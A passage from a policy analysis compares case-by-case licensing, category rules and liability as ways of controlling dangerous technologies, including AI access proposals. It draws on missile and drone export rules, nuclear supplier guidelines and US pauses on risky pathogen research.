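A reviewer who is free to weigh the facts can weigh them badly. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market because she thought the testing was inadequate. Seidman also describes an official with power over heart drugs who distrusted manufacturers and thought enough drugs were already on sale. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. In both cases, the outcome depended a good deal on who reviewed the application.

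Inconsistent decisions do more damage when nobody explains them. Remington's *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a review of a book by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, gives an example from Madison, Wisconsin. Police let students hold a street dance, then tried to stop another one nearby because a city ordinance prohibited it. A three-day riot followed. Remington admits nobody can identify its exact cause, but he thinks the way officials made the decision probably explains much of the students' frustration.

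Discretion also lets powerful people influence decisions, whether they work for an applicant or for the government. Shah (2025), in *Presidential Administrative Discretion*, argues that presidents have taken over decisions that belong to front-line officials. In one of Shah's examples, the first Trump administration imposed policies to force immigration officials to deny valid claims. A neutral review policy offers little protection if a superior can dictate the result.

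Davis accepted that discretion could cause injustice, but thought governments could control it without replacing every judgement with a rule. He had seen the problem in bank licensing, where federal agencies decided who could open a bank or a branch. In *Administrative Procedure in the Regulation of Banking*, he accused them of "systems of secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". Applicants and their competitors often could not see the examiner's report, learn why they had lost or look up earlier decisions.

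Kenneth Culp Davis wanted regulators to publish their policies, show the parties the evidence, state findings of fact and give written reasons that would guide later cases. He did not want trials, which he thought were a clumsy way to decide how many banks a town needed. His 1969 book, *Discretionary Justice*, extended the argument to all of government. It recommended confining discretion within limits, structuring it through open criteria and reasons, and checking it by having one official review another's decisions.

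One might object that published criteria turn case-by-case review back into a rule. Hessick and Hessick (2026) reply in *Facts, Policy, and Discretion* that any reason for a decision appeals to some principle broader than the facts of the case. A reviewer who refuses a sale because the buyer has diverted goods before already relies on a general view about such buyers. Publishing that view lets the next applicant address it.

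American export licensing already follows part of Davis's advice, with published tests, a written notice of reasons and an appeal. Other parts fit less well. Davis would let officials withhold evidence if they had a special reason, but in export control that exception may cover the intelligence report that decided the case. He also accepted that the public would sometimes suffer because officials could not refuse a bank on an unproven suspicion. With a 1% approval threshold, though, a 2% suspicion justifies refusal. Officials would then have to write in their finding, for example, that the buyer failed to explain where the tool was going, not that the buyer was a smuggler.

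Appeals need similar care. If every refused applicant could get a fresh decision from a second reviewer, harmful applicants would get a second chance too, and the yield would fall from 0.49B to 0.26B (see table). Limiting appeals to errors in the first decision, or requiring new evidence, avoids much of this problem.

It is also unclear how well Davis's remedies work. Reiss (1970), in another review titled *Discretionary Justice*, complains that the book offers no before-and-after studies showing that the remedies reduce injustice. Reiss adds that officials can get around open procedures by settling matters in private. The remedies still give some protection against pressure, because an official who must publish a reason cannot easily admit that a minister's friend asked for the licence. That protection is weaker if the minister can rewrite the criteria.

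### Reviewers need skill and time

Even a fair and open process is worth little if reviewers cannot tell harmful applicants from harmless ones. In the example, a reviewer who approves 90% of harmless applicants must catch more than about 55% of harmful ones to do better than refusing everyone. A reviewer who catches only half loses 0.11B per applicant, before counting the cost of the review.

Reviewers also need time to investigate, and a growing queue can lower the quality of their work. Adding vetoes makes the wait longer, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce the value of a good project, especially if a competitor acts first.

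Skilled reviewers may be hardest to find when a technology is new. Those who review applications to buy machine tools can study how earlier buyers disguised their purchases, but no such cases exist for a technology that nobody has yet misused. Its reviewers may not know which facts in an application matter, and the agency may not know whether they catch 80% of harmful applicants or 40%.

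## The case for sorting by category, and the case against prior permission

An agency with too few skilled reviewers can save them for the cases where their judgement matters most by sorting transactions in advance by item, destination and user. It can then ban some classes, allow others without review, and review only the rest. Opponents of prior permission would go further and let people use a new technology without asking, then hold them liable for any harm they cause.

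### Deciding in advance

The economic case for sorting draws on Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. A court or official settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, later, when applying it to what someone did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, since people have to figure out what a standard requires and officials have to apply it afresh each time.

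A rule is worth its cost when many similar cases arise. Suppose an agency spends $2 million studying a class of exports and writing a rule for it, and the rule saves $500 on each application. The rule pays for itself after 4,000 applications. A common machine part may draw that many, but a type of reactor that a dozen buyers want will not.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out how it applies to them. An exporter who can look up a ban will not waste months negotiating a sale that the agency would refuse. Case-by-case review is easier on exporters than an ordinary legal standard, because they get their answer before they ship, but they still have to wait for it.

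Kaplow treats the common complaint that rules catch harmless acts and miss harmful ones as a separate question, because a rule written in advance can be as detailed as its drafters like. The American chip rule, for instance, distinguishes buyers by where they are headquartered and who owns them. But each distinction makes the rule harder to write and gives applicants another boundary to evade.

### Sorting the applicants in the example

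In the running example, 2% of applicants would cause harm. Suppose the agency can divide applicants into two classes using easily checked facts, such as the destination. About 81% fall into a safe class with a 0.1% base rate of misuse, and the other 19% into a risky class with a 10% base rate. The table gives the value per applicant of each way of treating each class, before subtracting the cost of any review.

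| Class | Approve everyone | Review each file once | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (81% of applicants, 0.1% harmful) | 0.90B | 0.88B | 0 |
| Risky (19% of applicants, 10% harmful) | −9.0B | −1.17B | 0 |

The agency should approve everyone in the safe class and refuse everyone in the risky one. Without reviewing individual applications, this yields 0.81 × 0.90B, or about 0.73B per applicant across the pool, compared with 0.49B from reviewing every applicant.

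The gain comes entirely from fewer wrongful approvals. Out of 1,000 applicants, the agency approves about one harmful applicant instead of four, but it refuses 171 harmless ones instead of 98. All 171 are in the risky class, where an honest firm has no way to show that it differs from the others.

The agency can help some of these firms by moving the reviewers it no longer needs for the safe class to the risky one. Three independent reviewers, each with a veto, would make that class worth 0.58B per applicant and raise the yield for the whole pool to about 0.84B. They would carry out at most 570 reviews per 1,000 applicants, compared with 1,000 if one reviewer read every file.

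Sorting helps this much only because the two classes have such different base rates. If the rates were 1% and 3%, a single review would be worth doing in both classes, and the agency would treat them as it did before sorting.

Environmental agencies have long sorted activities by category. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, compare "general permits", which allow an activity for anyone who meets their terms unless the agency withdraws approval, with "specific permits", which leave it prohibited until the agency approves an individual application. They recommend general permits when an activity poses little risk and one instance is much like another, and specific permits when the risk is high and the instances vary widely. Other activities call for something in between, such as a notice of intent, where a firm tells the agency what it plans and may go ahead unless the agency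 stops it. American nuclear rules use general authorisations in a similar way.

Biber and Ruhl also list reasons to prefer a more general permit than this test suggests, such as the burden of paperwork on small firms. They warn against relying on any one of these reasons, especially political resistance. Under a general permit, however, the agency collects less information and the public has less say. If users don't even have to notify the agency, it doesn't know whom to inspect.

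ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, likewise recommends in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) that agencies keep burdens low while maintaining the protections the law requires.

### Disguises and outdated categories

Once an agency stops reviewing the category it considers safe, harmful applicants have a strong reason to disguise their orders as part of it. A weapons programme can order through a trading company in a friendly country, or describe a controlled part as a simpler one.

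A few harmful applicants who pass as safe can undo the benefit of sorting. Of the 1,000 applicants, 19 in the risky class are harmful. If three of them pass as safe, the yield falls from 0.73B to 0.43B, which is worse than reviewing everyone. If eight do, the agency would have done better to refuse everyone. Reviewing the safe class as well would bring the yield back up to about 0.55B, but the agency would again be reading four-fifths of the files. It needs to sort on facts that are hard to fake, but the easiest facts to check, such as a delivery address, may also be the easiest to fake.

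Applicants can benefit from a badly drawn category without lying. The Dakota Access oil pipeline relied on a general permit for small works in wetlands (Legal Planet, *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits*, 2016). Such a permit makes sense for a power line to a housing estate with one pole in a wetland, but is harder to justify for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (*General Permits*, 2016) accept the theory behind these permits but say that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse them. Two of the three are lawyers for an environmental group, but Biber and Ruhl also acknowledge that political pressure can turn general permits into a way to lower standards.

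Categories also go out of date unless someone revises them. Suppose a new version of an item in the safe class could do ten times as much harm. Approving the class outright would then be worth only about 0.01B per applicant, while reviewing it case by case would be worth 0.70B. An agency that did not notice the change would go on approving everyone. An item can also stay on a restricted list long after it has become ordinary. An official reading individual files has a chance to notice either change.

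Several current proposals would nevertheless sort access to AI. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concerns AI systems that can find or exploit weaknesses in software. It recommends promoting access to the least dangerous capabilities, managing access to those in the middle, and denying the most dangerous by default to everyone except selected defenders. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to lead such a scheme because AI companies' programmes are limited in scope.

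*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea to AI in general. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously, users of stronger ones would have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights could not be downloaded publicly.

By contrast, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A list of large developers probably needs revising less often than a list of dangerous models. But a small company could build or obtain a dangerous model and remain outside the category.

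### The case against asking first

A licensing system makes everyone who wants access ask for permission, including the 98% in the example who would do no harm. It also gives officials power over firms that have done nothing wrong. Liability affects only people who cause harm or who change their behaviour because they might have to pay damages.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the alternative "permissionless innovation". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting experiments go ahead, with targeted laws to deal with specific abuses, unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the government's role in Thierer's proposal as enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry to regulate itself. Supporters of licensing usually believe that the technology they want to control does pose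 a concrete threat, so much of the disagreement is about how much evidence makes a threat concrete.

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares AI models to speech. American law generally lets people publish without government approval and deals with fraud or defamation afterwards. He argues that models are closer to publications than to drugs, that reviews would be slow and political, and that foreign models would still be available. His example of delay is the safety review of new aircraft, which takes five to nine years. Reviews need not take that long, since American export licences take about two months on average. The comparison with speech is also weaker for a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers, because court-ordered compensation cannot undo the attack.

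The fear of political control is better supported. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and political content, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel thinks any such checkpoint will inevitably become a political tool. One example from a country that already censored the internet can't prove this, but it does show how a light requirement can grow into a stricter one.

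Licensing may arise even when the law does not require it. A US executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, yet The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* reported that such a requirement existed in practice. A company facing such informal demands lacks the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a formal system can provide.

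Besides relying on lawsuits, Castro and Loesel both want AI companies to keep voluntarily giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Castro also wants the government to put much more effort into securing vulnerable computer systems.

### When liability is enough

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

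Liability often makes better use of knowledge than licensing does, because a firm usually understands its own activity better than a regulator does. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take the right precautions. Liability can also cost less to administer. Shavell (2012) points out that under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, courts examine its precautions only after harm occurs. In the example, courts would examine at most 20 cases per 1,000 applicants, while a licensing agency would examine 1,000 files. But liability would prevent only the harms that the threat of a lawsuit deterred, and the rest would already have happened by the time courts examined them.

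A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows when that threat is too weak. Let x be what a firm spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of spending for society minimises

x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues it successfully and y is the value of its assets. If q is 1 and the firm can pay for the full harm, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

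Suppose a firm with assets of $1 billion sells a technology that could do $100 billion of damage, and victims would have a 50% chance of tracing the damage to the firm and winning in court. A $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, saving society $1 billion on average, a hundred times its cost. But because the firm can't pay more than its assets, the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by only $5 million, so the firm would not buy it.

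Regulation can require the safeguard whatever the firm's assets, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation does better than liability if firms are similar enough, or if the threat of paying damages is weak enough. Sorting firms into classes with separate standards could reduce the mismatch between the standard and each firm's risk, as long as the firms in each class pose fairly similar risks.

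It is often best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if damages are too unlikely or too small to influence any firm, the regulator has to rely on the standard alone. This is probably true of the worst misuses of dangerous technology, which could cost far more than any seller owns.

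Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty, because Shavell's model is about accidents. The buyer of a machine tool may be a foreign weapons programme that no court can reach. A court could make the seller pay instead, but the seller may not have known what the buyer intended.

Some opponents of licensing would also protect sellers from such claims. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers could voluntarily seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This avoids compulsory permission, but it depends on the certifiers being strict enough to replace the deterrent of those lawsuits.

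Liability can also discourage useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that some firms will stay out of a valuable market because courts make mistakes and even a careful firm cannot be sure of winning. Safety standards set in advance can draw these firms in if compliance reduces or removes their liability. A business may then prefer a clear rule to acting freely and risking a lawsuit.

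*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) combines liability with sorting by user. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker search the bank's software for unknown weaknesses. If the bank gets access to an AI model first, it can make repairs before the attacker can begin, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to use that time well. Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on extra defence than the reduction in harm is worth. A longer head start justifies equal or greater liability, but it also delays access for everyone else. Depending on the size of these effects, the best policy may be to withhold the AI model, release it in stages or release it to everyone at once. Staged release works in Gans's model because the bank can repair its software during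 the head start. It would help much less against a new pathogen if developing and distributing a vaccine took longer than the head start.

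## Whether a presumption of denial holds: nuclear and missile exports

The calculations so far assume that officials keep to whichever default they adopt. Missile and nuclear exports offer a way to check this, because supplier countries wrote down strict defaults for both decades ago and have been under pressure to sell ever since.

### The missile guidelines

The G7 governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 member countries. It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty. Each member applies shared guidelines through its own export laws and makes the final decision on its own sales.

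The MTCR guidelines divide controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever their purpose, and approve them only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances. Category II covers less sensitive parts, as well as missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. Members review these exports case by case. The guidelines ban all exports of factories that make Category I items "until further notice".

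The guidelines also call for case-by-case consideration of every transfer, including those in Category I. This is compatible with a presumption of denial, but it left room for a long argument about how firm the presumption was.

The thresholds were a rough way to identify missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces an account of how a US Defense Department working group chose them in 1983. An analyst at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450–1,000 kg. The 300 km range was based on Korea, the smallest region where planners expected such missiles to spread. A large surveillance drone can exceed both thresholds even if nobody would choose it to deliver a bomb.

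For decades the United States was stricter than the guidelines required. According to Wilson and Swope's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025), it had turned the presumption into "a policy of denial" and refused even close allies that had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists four foreign buyers of American Category I drones (Britain, France, Germany and Italy), all of them members of the regime.

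### How drones escaped the presumption

By the late 2010s, US officials thought this strictness was helping their competitors. Ford (2020), then the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, defended this view in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that slow drones posed little nuclear threat and that suppliers outside the regime were selling them with fewer safeguards.

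In March 2018 the United States proposed amending the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules so that members would treat most drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Members decide by consensus, and they did not reach it in more than two years of talks, which included five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries. In July 2020 the United States adopted the change alone. The White House invoked "national discretion" and said the government would "overcome" the presumption of denial for these drones. This reinterpreted the guidelines without changing their text. Drone manufacturers had wanted the change, but close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to go ahead, according to Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

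Ford defended the move by pointing out that any presumption can be rebutted, including the presumption of innocence, and complained that other governments had mistaken this one for a ban. That is a good argument about a single sale, but the 2020 policy set the presumption aside for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied, much as if a court had declared a class of defendants guilty in advance. A standing policy for a popular product is also hard to reconcile with "rare occasions". Ford's better argument is that the guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

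Within four months, the State Department had approved possible sales of the MQ-9B, a large General Atomics drone, to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which belongs to the regime. The Emirati deal later stalled. The department also approved a possible sale of eight to Qatar, another non-member, for an estimated $1.96 billion, according to Shephard's *US approves possible $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone sale for Qatar*.

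The second reinterpretation came in September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the missile guidelines do not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider" in place of Turkey and China. General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril are among the manufacturers expected to benefit, and the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s (Reuters, carried by Al-Monitor, 2025).

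It is odd that the Saudi sale still needed help, because the MQ-9 Reaper should already have had case-by-case review for five years. It was among the drones covered by the 2020 policy, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Reviewers may have remained reluctant after the presumption of denial ended. CSIS blames the State Department's nonproliferation offices, which wrote the guidance for applying the 2020 policy and added delays and conditions. Saudi Arabia is also a contentious customer for other reasons, so the missile rules may not have been the main obstacle.

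In January 2026 the Commerce Department amended its regulations on civilian drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) allows some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to go to close partners under a licence exception, but not if they can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The old Category I threshold therefore still limits the exception. The Bureau expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. A further rule in August raised one national security threshold from 30 minutes of flight to three hours, according to a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026).

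By July 2026 nearly a dozen countries were flying the MQ-9B or had ordered it, according to its manufacturer, GA-ASI (2026). The buyers include Britain and Germany, which had already obtained Category I drones under the presumption of denial, so not all of these sales resulted from the new policies.

### Space rockets

A rocket that launches satellites uses much the same technology as a ballistic missile, so the guidelines put both in Category I. The United States had supported the European and Japanese space programmes but generally refused to help newer ones, even in member countries. Wilson and Swope argue that this refusal pushed allies such as South Korea towards Russian suppliers.

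In January 2025 President Biden changed the policy by memorandum. A White House (2025) fact sheet describes case-by-case review of space rocket exports for "select and vetted" partners, and more flexibility on some military missiles and drones for partners with strong export controls. The memorandum kept the ban on complete production facilities and a general policy against helping non-members acquire Category I military missiles. This was also a reinterpretation, and the administration justified it by citing the needs of allies and the American defence industry.

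Two months later, according to Export Compliance Daily, a Commerce official said that many applications refused under the old policy "would easily be approved" under the new one, and suggested that companies resubmit them. If so, the default had determined the outcome of those applications, because the same application would now get a different answer. But this was a forecast, and it is unclear how many licences followed. CSIS later doubted whether officials had meaningfully put the change into practice.

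The strongest criticism comes from Van Diepen, a former US nonproliferation official, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. Western governments have opposed space launches by Iran and North Korea, arguing that space rockets and missiles are interchangeable. Van Diepen thinks this argument will be harder to make if the United States supplies rocket technology to its friends but refuses them missiles. Other governments could also use their own "national discretion" to supply America's adversaries. A single member's exception can therefore do more harm than the sale itself, although Van Diepen wrote just after the change and had no such case to report.

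### The nuclear suppliers' rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Like the missile regime, the group works by consensus and relies on its members' national laws.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's strictest guidelines concern enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can produce material for either power stations or bombs. From 1978 the group asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in exporting this technology, but did not define restraint.

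In 2011 the group amended the guidelines to add criteria for recipients. A recipient must belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, and must have no serious unresolved breach of its inspection agreements. It must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, along with either an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors wider access or a suitable regional arrangement. It must promise the supplier not to use the technology for explosives. In effect, the amendment bans transfers to any country that fails one of these criteria. A country that meets them all still has no right to the technology, because the older presumption remains and the supplier must also exercise its own judgement.

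The group had made its best-known exception three years earlier. Since 1992 its members had generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, except the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty, so it could not qualify. The United States wanted closer relations with India and business for its reactor companies, so it sought an exemption. In September 2008 the group granted India a waiver and kept the rule in force for everyone else. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

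Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada later sold India uranium, and Russia began building more reactors there. American companies have not yet built a reactor in India under the deal, although the US government did the most to secure it. The exemption also did not give India access to enrichment technology, because the 2011 criteria exclude countries outside the treaty.

China continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty and has never received an exemption. China justified some of these projects under an agreement it had made before joining the group in 2004. It did not cite India's waiver as a precedent, so the waiver may not have changed what China did. But members that had just made an exception for their own partner were in a weak position to object.

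### American controls on nuclear know-how

The US Energy Department controls the sharing of nuclear know-how under 10 CFR Part 810. A "general authorisation" lets a company share ordinary reactor technology with listed countries without applying, much like a licence exception. Anything else needs a "specific authorisation", which the Secretary of Energy can grant only after finding that the activity will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs a specific authorisation for any destination.

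Until 2015 the regulation listed the countries that needed specific authorisation, and all others had general authorisation. The department then reversed the list, so a country it has not considered now needs specific authorisation. This is the fail-safe design Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for computers. The regulation does not presume denial, however. In 2025, for example, the department gave the American company Holtec a specific authorisation to share small-reactor technology with named companies in India.

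The department went further for China in October 2018. Citing the risk of military use and theft, it announced a presumption of denial for new technology transfers, for small modular reactors and other advanced designs, and for any export to China General Nuclear. US prosecutors had charged the state-owned company in 2016 with conspiring to obtain American nuclear technology illegally. The department kept a presumption of approval for extending existing authorisations for technology that China already had. This distinction is sensible because refusing China technology it already has would prevent very little.

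Within months, the new policy led TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, to give up a plan to build its first experimental reactor in China with a state-owned partner. Gates said the change in US policy had made the project unlikely.

### Saudi Arabia and enrichment

US law requires a cooperation agreement with a country's government before American companies can export reactors or fuel there. When the United Arab Emirates signed one in 2009, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing. American officials called this the "gold standard" for later agreements, but Saudi Arabia refused for years to accept the same terms.

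In July 2026, the United States announced an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to enrichment in the kingdom (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The two governments had sought a deal during Biden's presidency and both of Trump's. Al-Monitor's *Why US-Saudi nuclear deal could encounter hurdles in Congress* (2026) expected lawmakers to question the deal's safeguards and Saudi Arabia's stated interest in acquiring nuclear weapons if Iran does.

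The administration sent the agreement to Congress in late August, starting a 90-day review, according to Parks's *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress* (2026). The administration said the deal still depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel (ABC News, *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026). In early December, AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

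Such an agreement takes effect without congressional approval when the review period ends, unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Because inaction counts as approval, supporters of the stricter terms need a majority in each house, and probably two-thirds to override a veto.

The agreement departs from the American policy behind the Emirati agreement, but it does not amend or waive the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria, which would still apply if a member wanted to sell Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. The departure from American policy may spread, because the Emirates can ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms.

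### Applications that nobody makes

A count of refusals can make a strict policy look lenient, since it leaves out TerraPower's cancelled project and any missile sale that a company never applied for because it knew the answer would be no.

Suppose 100 companies each have an interested foreign buyer. Under case-by-case review they all apply, and the agency refuses 30. Under a presumption of denial only the five with the best cases apply, and the agency refuses one.

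| | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Interested companies | 100 | 100 |
| Applications | 100 | 5 |
| Refusals | 30 | 1 |
| Refusal rate | 30% | 20% |
| Exports that do not happen | 30 | 96 |

The presumption has the lower refusal rate but stops more than three times as many exports. The number of approvals is more informative, since it falls from 70 to 4. But it doesn't show whether the presumption deterred companies or few buyers were interested.

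Companies sometimes design products to stay just below a threshold. General Atomics developed a version of its Predator drone that fell outside Category I and sold it to the United Arab Emirates. India and Russia advertised the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 km, just under the 300 km limit. These choices suggest that the rule influenced designs long before anyone applied for an export licence. They also show a weakness in the rule, because a buyer may be able to extend a missile's range by the missing 10 km.

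Purchases from other suppliers also suggest that the presumption of denial held. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was flying Turkish drones rather than American ones, which CSIS attributes to the missile export rules. Price may also have mattered, since the Turkish drones were much cheaper than the American Reaper.

The best evidence would come from comparing applications just before and just after a change in the default. If applications for space rocket parts rose sharply after January 2025, the increase would give a rough estimate of how many the old policy had discouraged. The estimate would leave out companies that had left the business. Researchers would also need the government to publish application data by type of item and review policy.

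### Did the presumption fail?

Drone exports suggest that a presumption of denial does not always hold. The United States reversed its default for large drones without amending the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines or getting the other members to agree. By then, the presumption was no longer preventing much. According to the Congressional Research Service, press and expert reports identify China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones.

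Nuclear technology also spread without any supplier approving an export. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export reviews cannot stop buyers who never apply for an export license, though a strict review policy may be part of why they turn to smugglers.

The other view is that the presumption worked by making exceptions rare, visible and difficult. The missile record supports this view well. CSIS wants to replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, yet it concedes in its paper that the old rule did "tremendous good" and helped stem or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. This carries more weight coming from a critic, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened without the regime, and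 those countries also faced war, sanctions or changes of government.

Exceptions were certainly hard to make at first. The 2020 drone policy took more than two years of failed diplomacy and a public decision by the president, over the objections of allies. As the commitment argument would lead us to expect, officials could not quietly approve a popular sale. But once a government has reinterpreted a presumption, it can cite its own precedent, and the second drone exception seems to have been much easier, requiring only a note to congressional committees and an announcement twelve days later.

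A presumption of denial can discipline officials through publicity only if they publish the exceptions, and they have not always done so. Wilson and Swope complained in March 2025 that the government had not said publicly which countries qualified for the new missile and space policy. By early 2019 the Energy Department had approved at least six authorisations to share nuclear know-how with Saudi Arabia, and had kept them secret at the companies' request. Ford notes that members of the missile regime had rarely disclosed when they thought the presumption had been rebutted.

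The evidence suggests that the presumption worked for about three decades and then failed for drones. It held while the members made most of the advanced missile technology and the thresholds roughly matched the danger. Neither condition remained true for drones. The written text was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference. American policy on selling ballistic missiles to non-members is still close to a ban.

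The flat ban on exporting production facilities has lasted better than the presumption of denial. The United States kept the ban in both its 2020 drone policy and its 2025 memorandum. This may be because a ban leaves less room for reinterpretation, but it has probably also faced less pressure, since a company that exports a whole factory creates a competitor, while one that exports a drone can sell the customer spare parts for years. That pressure may be growing, since CSIS also wants the United States to help Japan and Australia produce long-range missiles.

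## How predictable each default is: research on dangerous pathogens

A ban on a kind of experiment is harder to follow than a ban on exporting missile factories, because people rarely disagree about what a missile factory is, but scientists can disagree about whether the ban covers a planned experiment. Since 2014 the United States has tried several defaults for funding risky research on pathogens: a pause, case-by-case review, a second pause and, in July 2026, a ban on some of that research.

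Predictability is how well an applicant can foresee the outcome and timing of an application before investing in it. It is different from leniency. A laboratory that is certain it will be refused can put its money into other work, while one that will probably be approved, but doesn't know when, may not know what to do.

### What it costs not to know

Suppose 100 laboratories each have an idea for a project. A project is worth 10 if the agency approves it, and the agency would approve 40 of the 100. The table compares the results when the laboratories know which 40 with the results when they have no information about which ones.

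| Cost of preparing each application | Laboratories know the answer | Laboratories cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 apply, total value 280 | All 100 apply, total value 100 |
| 5 | 40 apply, total value 200 | Nobody applies, total value 0 |

When an application costs 3, 60 laboratories waste their work because they can't predict the agency's decision. When it costs 5, a 40% chance of gaining 10 doesn't justify applying, so nobody does. An agency willing to approve 40 projects then receives no applications, the same result as under a flat ban. Real applicants usually have some idea of their chances, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

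Uncertain timing does similar damage. A doctoral student with four years of funding takes a serious risk by starting a project that the government might suspend for two years.

### The first pause and the panel that followed

The argument began in 2011 with two studies of H5N1 bird flu funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. People called this work "gain-of-function" research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which includes much harmless biology. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the term came from policy debates and is not strictly scientific. Each policy since 2011 has had to define which part of this research it covers.

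In October 2014 the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it believed the pause covered. Laboratories learned their projects' status from these letters, but only after they had won their grants and begun work. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause had no fixed end and lasted just over three years.

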